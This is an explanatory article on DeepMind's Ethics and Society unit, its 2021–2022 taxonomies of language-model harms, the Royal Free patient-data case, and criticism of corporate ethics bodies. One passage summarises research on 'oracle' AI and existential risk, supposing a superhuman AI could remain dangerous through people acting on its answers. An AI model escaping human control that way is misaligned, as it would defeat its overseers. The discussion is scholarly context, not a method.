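# DeepMind Ethics and Society and its classifications of harm from language models

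## What do "language model", "sociotechnical" and "alignment" mean here?

DeepMind Ethics and Society was a research unit that DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory owned by Google's parent company, opened in October 2017. Four years later, twenty-three researchers published a classification of the harms that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, might cause. It came out as a long report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), and a shorter conference paper, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). Sean Legassick, one of the unit's two founding heads, is an author of both. However, both author lists give the in-house affiliation only as "DeepMind", without mentioning the unit, so the papers alone are not enough evidence to call the classifications the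 unit's work.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google bought the company in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). Hassabis ran the laboratory until 5 August 2026, when Alphabet said that he would become the laboratory's chairman and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, would take over daily operations (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). The unit and both papers date from before the merger.

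### Language models

A language model is a statistical model of text. It assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens, which are the words, word fragments or characters into which software cuts a text. For a sequence $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the probability of the whole is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=p(w_1)\,p(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots p(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

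This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution whatever, so nothing about language has gone in yet. The modelling lies in the estimates on the right-hand side. Developers take a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers (its parameters), run batches of text through it, and shift the parameters so that the tokens that really came next get higher probability. In the usual notation, training lowers the quantity

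$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over the training text. The loss $L$ falls when the model puts more probability on what people in fact wrote next. Nothing else lowers it.

Such a model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If the sequence opens with a user's question (a "prompt"), the likely continuations include answers, so a person can hold a conversation with a text predictor.

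The idea of a language model is much older than chatbots. In the 1970s and 1980s, Frederick Jelinek's group worked on speech recognition, where the task is to find the sentence that best fits a recording. The probability of a sentence given the recording is proportional to $p(\text{language}) \times p(\text{input}\mid\text{language})$. The first factor is how likely anyone is to say that sentence, and the second is how likely the sentence is to produce that sound. Because the first factor doesn't depend on the sound, a good general model of language could help with any task that produces text, such as translation. Weidinger and colleagues trace the history from Jelinek to the transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and then to the rapid growth in parameters and training data that led to the term "large language model".

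A probable sentence need not be a true one, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in the training text, and that 60 of the writers went on with "Sydney" and 40 with "Canberra". (The capital is Canberra.) If the model gives "Sydney" probability $q$ and "Canberra" the rest, its loss on these sentences is

$$-60\log q-40\log(1-q)$$

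which is lowest at $q=0.6$, where it comes to about 67 in natural logarithms. A model that knew its geography and gave "Canberra" 99 per cent would have a loss of about 277. The training objective would push it back towards the popular mistake.

The same arithmetic matters for fairness. Suppose that in sentences about a surgeon, the next pronoun is "he" four times in five and "she" once. A well-trained model gives "he" a probability of 0.8. If the program that draws the tokens always takes the most probable one, it writes "he" every time, and "she" disappears from the output. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues suggest this rule as a possible reason why models entrench majority norms. They call the rule common in one chapter, but say in the appendix that it often performs poorly and that methods with a little randomness do better. Plain random sampling would keep the skew at about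 the level in the training text, which may already be unfair.

Real models are less crude than this. They base each prediction on all the preceding text, so an encyclopaedia-style opening can make "Canberra" more likely. Developers can also add training objectives beyond next-word prediction. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2022 paper, but they aim to describe the risks of "raw" models, before anyone has built a particular product on them. Their only exception is general conversational agents.

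### Bias and the word "sociotechnical"

A statistician could call the surgeon model unbiased. In classical statistics, bias is the gap between a model's predictions and the ground truth. If the ground truth is the training text, a model that gives "he" a probability of exactly 0.8 has no gap. Researchers who study the social effects of technology use "bias" to mean a skew that leads to unjust treatment of people because of their sex, religion, age, disability or similar traits. By that standard the same model may well be biased. "Discrimination" also has two senses, since in machine learning it traditionally meant only telling one category from another. The 2021 report has an appendix that distinguishes these senses. It is worth reading first, because much of the argument about "biased" models is between people who mean different things by the word.

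The social sense belongs to the first of two research traditions in this subject. Its researchers study systems that are in use, or close to it, and ask who bears the harm and who is responsible for it. An early text is *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (*California Law Review*, 2016). Weidinger and colleagues cite it for the point that injustice can enter a system when people collect and label the data, choose what the system should predict, or decide which facts about a person it may use.

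Amazon's attempt to build a recruitment tool shows how hard the problem can be to fix. The tool ranked applicants by their CVs and marked down those whose CVs contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected for that word, but the tool still favoured men because it had learned from Amazon's hiring history, which favoured men. The company had too little data on successful female applicants to retrain the tool, and abandoned the project. No one had to intend this bias, and fitting the hiring data more closely would not have removed it.

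A "sociotechnical" account treats harm as the joint product of a system, the people who use it and the institutions around it. The 2021 report gives the example of a factual statement that can count as sex education in one setting and as profanity in another. To extend the example, suppose a model produces a plain, accurate sentence about how a condom works. The sentence does good on a health website for teenagers. The same words, given the same probabilities by the model, may amount to harassment if an office assistant inserts them unasked into a manager's message to a junior colleague.

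So nobody can tell whether the output is harmful by inspecting the model alone. A filter does not solve this, because one strict enough to protect the junior colleague everywhere would also remove the sentence from the health website. Weidinger and colleagues note that online platforms have suppressed sex education by mistaking it for adult content. They add that such mistakes may do the most harm to marginalised groups who rely on safe places online.

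If harm depends on the setting, as this view holds, any list of harms drawn up before the setting is known has to stay general. A developer of a raw model does not yet know who the users will be. The paper concedes that although some aspects of fairness can be considered early, more specific assessments have to wait for a concrete application.

### Alignment and existential risk

Researchers in the second tradition start from capability. They ask whether an AI system will do what people intend, especially once it is more capable than the people who built it. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend or, on a more demanding definition, what is right. These goals can conflict, as when a model writes a convincing scam letter at a fraudster's request.

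*Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines how safe an AI of superhuman intelligence would be if it were an "oracle", able to act on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. One reason is that a person who reads an answer may act on it, so the restriction is only as effective as the reader's judgement. The paper is about a hypothetical machine, but a language model that returns only text has the same outward form.

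Only some of this work concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a lesser catastrophe from which humanity's prospects would never recover. A civilisation that survives but is permanently stuck under some terrible arrangement would count. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examines the possibility that an AI far beyond human ability could cause such an outcome.

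Both versions of the DeepMind classification leave out long-term risks from advanced AI. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues exclude risks that depend on superintelligence, or on capabilities they expected to be several years off, and refer readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. In the 2022 paper, they say that many of their risks "intersect with longer-term concerns" and again refer readers elsewhere. They excluded these risks to limit the scope of the classification, which doesn't imply that the risks are small. Zac Kenton, a co-author of both papers, also worked on the long-term questions and is the first author of one of the works they recommend on the subject.

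An ordinary error like the one about Canberra can interest both traditions. An alignment researcher will notice that the training objective was to predict text, which differs from the user's goal of getting the truth. Someone who studies social effects will ask whose writing the model was trained on and who gets hurt by relying on the answer.

### Responsible innovation

The authors of the classification place it under neither of these headings. They present it as a contribution to "responsible innovation", a term from the study of science policy. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it its standard form in 2013, in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. Responsible innovation, on their definition, means taking care of the future by looking after science and innovation collectively in the present. They divide the work into four dimensions:

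- anticipation, which means asking "what if?" about a technology's effects while there is still time to change it;
- reflexivity, which means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and commitments;
- inclusion, which means bringing in the public and others outside the project;
- responsiveness, which means being able to change course in the light of all this.

Responsible innovation is a looser idea than a numbered framework suggests. In *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues admit that the term "lacks definition and clarity", in practice as well as in concept. They also name the four dimensions slightly differently, as anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive. In their 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues paraphrase the idea in one sentence, writing that innovators should anticipate, reflect upon and evaluate a technology's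 benefits and risks, engage multiple perspectives and communities as they do so, and then act on what they learn.

A list of possible harms mainly serves the first of these demands. The 2021 report covers only risks and leaves benefits to separate work, so it does not attempt the full evaluation that the definition calls for. On inclusion, the report draws on literature from many fields and on reports by civil society organisations, but it describes the writing as a collaboration within DeepMind and leaves work with outside communities to a later stage. Responsiveness is even harder to judge from a document because it depends on whether a laboratory changes what it builds.

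## Why did DeepMind found an ethics unit in 2017, and who were its fellows?

DeepMind announced the unit on 3 October 2017 in a short post by Sean Legassick and Verity Harding, who would run it. Legassick had been a technology consultant. Harding came from Google, where she had led public policy for the European business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

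Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that the unit had two aims: to support engineers and researchers in applying ethics to their own work, and to prepare the public to foresee and steer what AI does to society. They argued that technology is not value neutral, so the people who make it bear some responsibility for its effects. They added that good science doesn't guarantee social progress, and that someone has to build in protections from the beginning. They started from the premise that AI applications should stay under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes, and they wanted research to work out what that requires in practice.

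Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that the unit had eight full-time researchers, six outside fellows and nine partner institutions, and planned to reach 25 full-time employees within a year. SiliconANGLE also reported a staff of eight. Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit* reported six, possibly confusing the staff with the fellows. DeepMind expected the unit's first papers in 2018.

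Legassick and Harding also adopted five principles, developed with the fellows, other academics and civil society groups. The research was to be socially beneficial, rigorous and evidence-based, transparent and open, diverse and interdisciplinary, and collaborative and inclusive. As part of this, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit*, the unit promised to submit its papers to peer review, to disclose how it funded research and not to influence the researchers it gave grants to.

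Other technology companies were making similar moves, and Microsoft had set up an internal AI ethics advisory panel, Aether, that July. DeepMind was a founding member of the Partnership on AI, an industry body for developing good practice. The news agency AFP, in *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017), presented the launch as the sector's latest attempt to calm fears that AI would escape human control. DeepMind also had its own reasons, because it had an ethics board that it wouldn't discuss, and three months earlier a regulator had ruled against a hospital for giving it patient records.

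### The ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms included an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Alphabet's DeepMind sets up ethics and society unit*. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) attributes the story to sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. Over the following years, DeepMind maintained that the board existed but would not name its members or describe their discussions. Journalists at the Guardian complained that the company would not even confirm that the board had met.

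In spring 2016 Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review that he would probably disclose the names of the board's members "shortly", but DeepMind still had not published them when the unit opened eighteen months later. He also said he was trying to convene a second, external board for several computing companies to share. The blogger pbokelly (2016) reproduced the passage in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*. Hassabis added that his engineers did not yet need ethics advice when they planned experiments: "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about." The board's purpose for the moment was to get "everyone up to speed".

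In 2019, the magazine *1843*, from the publisher of The Economist, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the acquisition told the magazine that DeepMind and Google had signed it in the year before the deal. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, the board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. AGI usually means a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and none existed at the time. Futurism reported from the same article that Hassabis and his original team, rather than Google, controlled the board.

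The claim that nobody has ever named a member also needs qualification. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, the rocket company, quoting Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and Hassabis was angry afterwards because he believed they had used what they heard there to help found OpenAI, a rival laboratory. OpenAI dates from December 2015, so a safety board of some kind had met by then. According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), the ethics board did not convene until early 2016. The two accounts may concern different bodies, or the same body at different stages.

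In October 2017 DeepMind had two ethics groups, an internal board and the new unit. Quartz reported that co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told Wired UK the board dealt with the ethics of general intelligence, a problem he placed 10 to 30 years away. The new unit would study the "real-world impacts" of AI, including biased algorithms, accountability and autonomous weapons.

This was a reasonable way to divide the work, and it roughly matches the split between two research traditions that later separated the language model classifications from work on alignment. It also left a gap. When Hassabis said in 2016 that his engineers had nothing to worry about yet, he was thinking of experiments in AI, but DeepMind had already been under contract for half a year to process the records of 1.6 million hospital patients.

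### The Royal Free case

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust runs National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in London. DeepMind began working with it in July 2015, after clinicians from the trust approached the company, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), a group of outsiders whom DeepMind had appointed. The work produced an app called Streams, which automatically checked patients' test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. If it found any, it sent an alert to a clinician's phone, along with information about the patient's earlier conditions.

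DeepMind needed data to build and test the app. On 30 September 2015 the trust signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial patient records, with identifying information, on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. Most of these people would never have had a kidney injury. An alert system needs to cover patients who are not yet ill, because nobody knows in advance whose kidneys will fail. But that is a stronger argument for giving a working app access to current patients' records than for handing over five years of records to test an app still under development.

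The arrangement became a public controversy in 2016, when New Scientist investigated it. In June medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, and to the National Data Guardian, an official who advises the health service on patient confidentiality. The Guardian's office wrote to the trust that December, and its *FOI release* shows that it held back its correspondence until the ICO had finished. The Guardian's view became public before then. According to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*, she said in February 2017 that the trust had an "inappropriate legal basis" for copying the data to develop Streams.

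The regulator announced its own finding on 3 July 2017. According to the press release, ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, and one of the shortcomings was that it had not adequately told patients that their data would be part of a test. medConfidential counted breaches of four of the Act's principles. The ICO asked the trust to do four things:

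- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials;
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials that used personal data;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps to ensure transparency;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the Commissioner, who could publish them.

The ICO did not fine the Royal Free. The law firm A&O Shearman explained in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) that a fine would have required a failure likely to cause people "substantial damage or substantial distress", and doubted that this failure could have met the test.

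The ICO ruled against the hospital trust, which it held responsible for the decision to share its patients' records. Press reports often left this unclear, and Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the regulator had found DeepMind itself to have handled the data unlawfully. The distinction matters legally, but it doesn't settle whether DeepMind acted well, since a company can keep to its contract and still take more data than it should have asked for. DeepMind responded on the day of the ruling with a post by Suleyman and Dominic King, a colleague on the health work. *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017) opened with the patients who die preventably of conditions like kidney injury, and with nurses' praise for the app.

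DeepMind already had some outside scrutiny. It had announced the nine health reviewers in February 2016, together with its new health division. They were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000, which they overspent by more than £9,000 in the year of the report, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. They also had full access to the health division's work. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017), Suleyman said that DeepMind had picked people "who could be angry and critical".

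The reviewers published their report two days after the regulator's ruling. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* recorded that they agreed the original data-sharing agreement had lacked clarity, but found no evidence that anyone had breached a contract. Quartz reported that at a briefing they seemed unsure how DeepMind used AI on health data. Other descriptions of the work also conflicted. Suleyman and King described Streams as a use of mobile technology, while VentureBeat described the partnership as a project to develop AI. Even so, the panel showed that DeepMind could give named outsiders access to its work and let them publish what they found. But the panel was formed more than four months after the trust signed the agreement, too late to review it beforehand.

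### Did the hospital case lead to the unit?

Several journalists linked the unit's launch to the Royal Free health data controversy. SiliconANGLE mentioned the controversy in its headline, and TechCentral.ie expected the launch to repair some of the damage to DeepMind's image. Legassick and Harding did not mention the Royal Free in their announcement.

DeepMind had been preparing the unit for 18 months, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). Preparations therefore began in about April 2016, two months before medConfidential's complaint and more than a year before the ICO's ruling, so the ruling can't have prompted them. But the wider controversy over the hospital data grew during the same months and could easily have influenced the plans. It could also have affected when DeepMind chose to announce the unit.

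The unit was poorly suited to remedying the Royal Free case, which is another reason to doubt that this was its main purpose. Telling patients what happens to their records is an old and fairly well understood duty, and the trust needed a lawyer and a privacy assessment more than research into the future of society. SiliconANGLE suggested that an in-house ethics team could steer DeepMind away from such misuse, but Quartz saw no indication that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

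That October, Suleyman described a much broader motive in *Fair AI needs a fair society. How do we deliver?*, a guest contribution to the newsletter Exponential View. Suleyman (2017) argued that AI systems would not "magically discover how to do the right thing", and that society would have to decide how to use, govern and control them. He thought the technology industry measured its success badly, using valuations, user numbers and revenue as crude proxies that largely ignored a product's wider effects. He also wrote that public faith in the industry was lower than ever. The sincere and commercial motives are hard to separate here, since a company that wants to work with hospitals and governments needs their trust, whatever its founders believe. Most likely, Suleyman wanted such a unit anyway and the hospital case made it more urgent.

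### The six fellows

The fellows were unpaid advisers from outside DeepMind. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) listed all six, but it called them all academics, though two were not, and misidentified Bostrom as a physicist.

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, directed the Future of Humanity Institute and had written *Superintelligence*.
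- Diane Coyle was professor of economics at the University of Manchester.
- Edward Felten, of Princeton University, worked on computer science and public affairs.
- Christiana Figueres, a climate change expert, was the convener of Mission 2020, a campaign on greenhouse gas emissions.
- James Manyika was a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey and chaired its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute.
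- Jeffrey Sachs, an economist, was a senior adviser to the United Nations.

The fellows were a distinguished and rather establishment group, with economics and public policy well represented. Legassick and Harding valued them for "the diversity of thought they represent", and Bostrom and Figueres certainly differ in outlook. But none of the fellows had made the study of discrimination by algorithms their main work, although the announcement praised such research. Legassick and Harding cited as groundbreaking Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms, and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's examination of the broader consequences of AI for social systems.

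Bostrom's presence also seems at odds with Suleyman's division of labour, which left general intelligence to the internal board. Bostrom was the philosopher best known for worrying about general intelligence, yet he had joined the ethics unit. The unit did not leave the subject entirely to the board, however. Gizmodo noted that its list of challenges included managing AI risk and settling questions of AI morality and values.

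DeepMind said the fellows would "help provide oversight, critical feedback and guidance for our research strategy and work program", in a description quoted in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (2023). (The Council's website now dates the post to 2023, but the post discusses the launch as news.) The oversight covered the unit's research. A fellow could tell Harding and Legassick that they were studying the wrong question or had neglected a group of people, but nothing in the description gave the fellows a vote on which products DeepMind built or which hospital it signed a contract with.

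The fellows' terms look weaker still beside those of the other two bodies. The health reviewers had a budget and a right of access, and they published their own report. The internal board, if *1843*'s source was correct, had a contractual claim on DeepMind's most important future invention. The fellows had only their reputations to use as leverage. A public resignation by Sachs or Figueres would have embarrassed Google, but an adviser can resign only once, and the threat of it does little to influence ordinary decisions.

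At least one of the fellows, Manyika, later joined Google, and he was among its leaders by April 2023, when Hassabis announced the merger that created Google DeepMind. Hassabis wrote that he, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, the AI researcher Jeff Dean and Manyika had built "a fantastic partnership" in coordinating their work. This shows how close some of DeepMind's independent advisers were to the company, though it is no evidence that Manyika advised it badly as a fellow. Even in 2017, McKinsey had recently joined the Partnership on AI, of which DeepMind was a founding member.

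### Objections at the launch

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine, objected that DeepMind's unit was internal to a company that was itself part of Google. The industry group techUK had just suggested that Britain needed an independent institution to lead public debate on data and AI, and a year earlier a parliamentary committee had proposed a standing commission on AI. The Council's author argued that DeepMind's unit would be a useful source of knowledge but could not fill such a role, because it would not have the independence "essential for building public confidence".

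Suleyman answered complaints of this kind by saying that DeepMind wanted to surround its engineers and researchers with people who could offer other perspectives, Science Trends reported. This argument has some merit, because an ethicist who works near the engineers can raise a problem while a system is still being designed and is easy to change. An outside commission will usually hear of the system after the launch. Being close to the engineers helps the unit put ethics into practice, which is the first half of its dual aim, but it doesn't address the Council's complaint, because people who distrust a company won't be reassured by advice that the company gives itself.

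Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, whose criticisms Silicon Republic relayed, asked who was funding the unit and how a business that hoped to profit from AI could fund impartial research into its ethics. DeepMind's promises on grants were a partial answer. They meant that academics with DeepMind money should be free to reach unwelcome conclusions, and that readers should be able to find out who had paid. But a funder can still affect what gets studied by choosing at the start whom to fund and which questions to ask, and a promise not to interfere afterwards does not limit that choice.

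Lomas also wanted DeepMind to name the members of the older ethics board, or at least explain why it would not. DeepMind seems to have had the most trouble answering this objection. Suleyman's division of labour explains why the company might want two bodies, but not why one of them should be secret. If anything, it makes the secrecy harder to defend, since the body that met in private was responsible for the technology with the highest stakes, and the body that promised to publish had no authority over it.

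Hassabis later doubted that such boards work. In a passage from Mallaby's book, quoted in *williamkiely's shortform*, he recalled that DeepMind had wanted a guarantee of safety from Google that would not depend on trust. He had come to think this was very difficult, and said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

A milder criticism came from one of the unit's partners, the RSA, a British charity that works on social and economic reform. The RSA's *Let's embrace AI but first we need to reboot economic democracy* (2017) welcomed the unit as corporate leadership and said that the RSA was pleased to take part. But it argued that even companies with an ethical mission have "a one-sided relationship" with everyone else, in which they exercise power benevolently. It proposed spreading that power more evenly through cooperative ownership, shared control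 of data and formal deliberation among citizens. This criticism goes deeper than the complaints about independence and funding, because DeepMind would still decide what to do with the unit's findings even if the unit had perfect staff and generous disclosure.

Quartz's reporter wrote more bluntly that large technology companies had spent a year making a show of ethics and had produced "little of value", and that the Partnership on AI had done little since May except repost its board members on Twitter. The warning was fair but weak as a prediction, because the unit was a day old and employed researchers, which the Partnership had done little to match. Gizmodo suggested a more useful test, which was whether Google would follow the unit's advice if that meant staying out of a profitable market or limiting what its products could do.

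## What did the unit study, and what became of it?

The unit organised its research under six themes:

- privacy, transparency and fairness, which includes what companies may do with people's data and whether a system treats some groups worse than others;
- economic impact, including what automation does to jobs;
- governance and accountability, or who sets the rules for AI and who answers for its mistakes;
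- managing AI risk, from deliberate misuse to unintended consequences;
- AI morality and values, the question of what a system should treat as right;
- AI and the world's complex challenges, or how the technology could help with problems such as climate change.

BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* reported that one of the unit's questions was what new risks to society emerge when AI systems begin to interact with one another and with existing human systems, and how people can stay in control. None of the six themes named language models or any other particular technology.

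This was a large programme for eight people. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about values, and economists had been writing about automation for decades. The unit could hope to add something by working close to DeepMind's engineers or by paying outside specialists, and Legassick and Harding planned to do both.

The five principles covered how to do this work, and some committed the unit to much more than others. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* summarised social benefit as AI that serves the "global social and environmental good", an aim too broad for anyone to show that the unit had missed it. For rigour, the unit promised only peer review. For diversity, it promised to use many disciplines and points of view, and for inclusiveness, to support both public and academic debate. Its commitments on transparency were the most detailed, and an outsider could check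 them. Besides its promises on grants, according to Science Trends, the unit would disclose whom it worked with and on what, and ensure that outside collaborators disclosed any money they had received from it.

Science Trends also reported that a panel including Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, and Mike Bracken, a former digital chief in the British government, would review the unit's conclusions. Both men sat on the panel for DeepMind's health division, so the outlet probably confused the two bodies.

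The unit's public events and some of its grants are easy to trace, but the research it had promised from 2018 is much harder to find because the DeepMind researchers who wrote on these themes gave only the company's name as their affiliation.

### Lectures and a citizens' jury

The unit began with events, one of the earliest of which, according to DeepMind's year-end review, *2017*, was a Wired Live conference session on biased algorithms and on restricting lethal autonomous weapons. The speakers included people from Human Rights Watch and the British armed forces, as well as Joy Buolamwini, who leads the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against discrimination by AI.

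The day after the unit opened, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced that it and DeepMind would jointly produce a series of public lectures. By the following spring, it described DeepMind as the supporter of the series, which it called You and AI. The Society's research had found that only one in ten people in the UK recognised the term "machine learning". Demis Hassabis gave the first talk on 30 April 2018. In announcing the series, the Royal Society (2018) quoted him as saying that a good ethical outcome depends on "the quality of societal debate and accountability" as well as on algorithms and data.

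The opening lecture, by the sponsor's chief executive, looks a little like advertising, but the later speakers did not simply promote the industry. The Royal Society (2018) programme listed the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork on fairness in June, Kate Crawford on biased data and inequality in July, and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, on AI and work in September. The series was to end with large events in Manchester and at the Barbican in London, where the audience could put questions to a panel. These speakers covered two of the unit's themes, fairness and economic impact, fairly well. Organisers learn little from a lecture about what the audience wants, though, and the unit's other large public project did more to find out.

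The RSA, the reform charity that had welcomed the unit at its launch, ran a project called the Forum for Ethical AI. The RSA described the forum in its FAQ as part of "DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme", and thanked the programme for its support in its first report on the project. Few other pieces of work have a documented link to the unit by name. The RSA said it originally planned a series of citizens' juries on AI in criminal justice and in democratic debate. It eventually held one jury, on automated decision systems, which are computer systems that make, or help someone make, decisions about people or businesses, with or without AI.

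A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who spend several days hearing evidence on a policy question and then try to agree on an answer. A recruitment agency found 29 people across England and Wales, with a range of ages, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. They met over four days in 2018 to decide under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use such systems. DeepMind commissioned and paid for the jury but had no part in designing or running it, according to the RSA's final report, *Democratising decisions about technology* (October 2019). The RSA kept editorial control.

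The RSA also commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 2,074 adults. Only 32 per cent knew that anyone used AI to make decisions, and 9 per cent knew of automated decision systems in criminal justice. After being told about the systems, 60 per cent opposed using them in recruitment and in criminal justice.

The jurors, who had more time, gave answers that depended on the setting. They broadly supported automated decisions in the NHS, because they trusted it and knew it was short of resources. Their main worry there was that a system's training data might later help insurers decide on claims, which was a reasonable fear so soon after the Royal Free case. They were much warier of the police using facial recognition, and some of them distrusted the police. They were surprisingly generous to their own employers, and would have welcomed an unbiased machine's view on a pay rise if they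 knew it was being used and what it was looking for.

This is close to the sociotechnical view of harm, although the jurors arrived at it without the theory. Their conditions were more demanding than a technology company might have liked. They wanted training data to be unbiased and limited to what the task required. They also wanted audits by independent outsiders, a legal right to an explanation, and a right of appeal. In many cases, they insisted that a trained professional make the final decision.

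The RSA said that the 29 jurors were not statistically representative, and compared them with a criminal jury, whose authority comes from having heard the evidence. It acknowledged that its staff wrote the summaries of what the jurors had said, although the jurors then checked them, and that citizens' juries often have to answer a question that someone else has framed. The RSA also noted that the process seemed to calm some of the more alarmist fears, which would have suited the funder. But the jurors called for outside audits and new legal duties, so the funder was probably not trying to buy a convenient verdict.

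Matthew Taylor, the RSA's chief executive, concluded that large technology companies should build this kind of deliberation into their own governance. In autumn 2018 DeepMind ran three half-day roundtables with Involve, a British charity for public participation, for people who were already consulting the public about AI. Involve's *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* set out the roundtables' recommendations. Advice on how to consult the public still falls short of letting the public decide anything, which was the RSA's complaint when the unit opened.

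### Grants to universities

The unit's partners included the AI Now Institute at New York University, the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research, and the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. The Oxford institute is the best case for checking whether the unit kept its promises about money.

In 2017 DeepMind agreed to fund an Oxford project on explainable and accountable algorithms. The project started in January 2018 under Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, and supported some of the work of her colleague Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist. In *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, Williams (2019) found that the pair had published two papers on algorithmic accountability since the project began without acknowledging the funding. When he asked their Oxford institute for papers that did acknowledge money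 from Google or DeepMind, it provided four, all written or published from April 2019 onwards.

The institute replied that it listed its corporate supporters on its website and that outside money did not compromise its research. It added that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation in papers that acknowledged DeepMind's support. These are good reasons to doubt that DeepMind was buying their opinions, but they don't fully answer the complaint about disclosure. Someone who reads a paper on accountability should not have to search a university's website to learn who paid for it. The unit had promised that its collaborators would disclose its funding, but the two papers in question did not mention it.

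DeepMind told Williams that it had made "unrestricted donations" to Oxford, but it had said on its website that the money would support this particular project. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor whom Williams quotes, objected to companies funding any research into the ethics of their own business.

In December 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt, with the machine learning specialist Chris Russell, began a larger programme on the governance of new technologies. The institute did not list DeepMind among the funders in *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (2019), though this doesn't show that DeepMind had stopped supporting their work.

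### When is a difference between groups unfair?

Before her lecture, Dwork said that a major challenge was "to even define, let alone achieve, algorithmic fairness". DeepMind researchers Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac worked on this problem in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019). They argued that judging whether a system is fair requires first knowing what produced the differences in the data it learned from.

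A causal Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for a variable and each arrow for a direct causal influence, together with the probability of each variable given the variables that point to it. Their main example is college admissions. Let $A$ be an applicant's gender, $Q$ their qualifications, $D$ the department they apply to and $Y$ the decision to admit or reject. In the simplest version, gender affects the choice of department, and all three of the others affect the decision:

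$$p(a,q,d,y)=p(a)\,p(q)\,p(d\mid a)\,p(y\mid a,q,d)$$

Gender can therefore affect the decision in two ways. The direct path, $A\to Y$, means that a college treats two people with the same qualifications and choice of department differently because of their gender. Chiappa and Isaac call this path "certainly" unfair. The indirect path, $A\to D\to Y$, means that women more often apply to certain departments, which may be harder to get into. This path could be fair or unfair.

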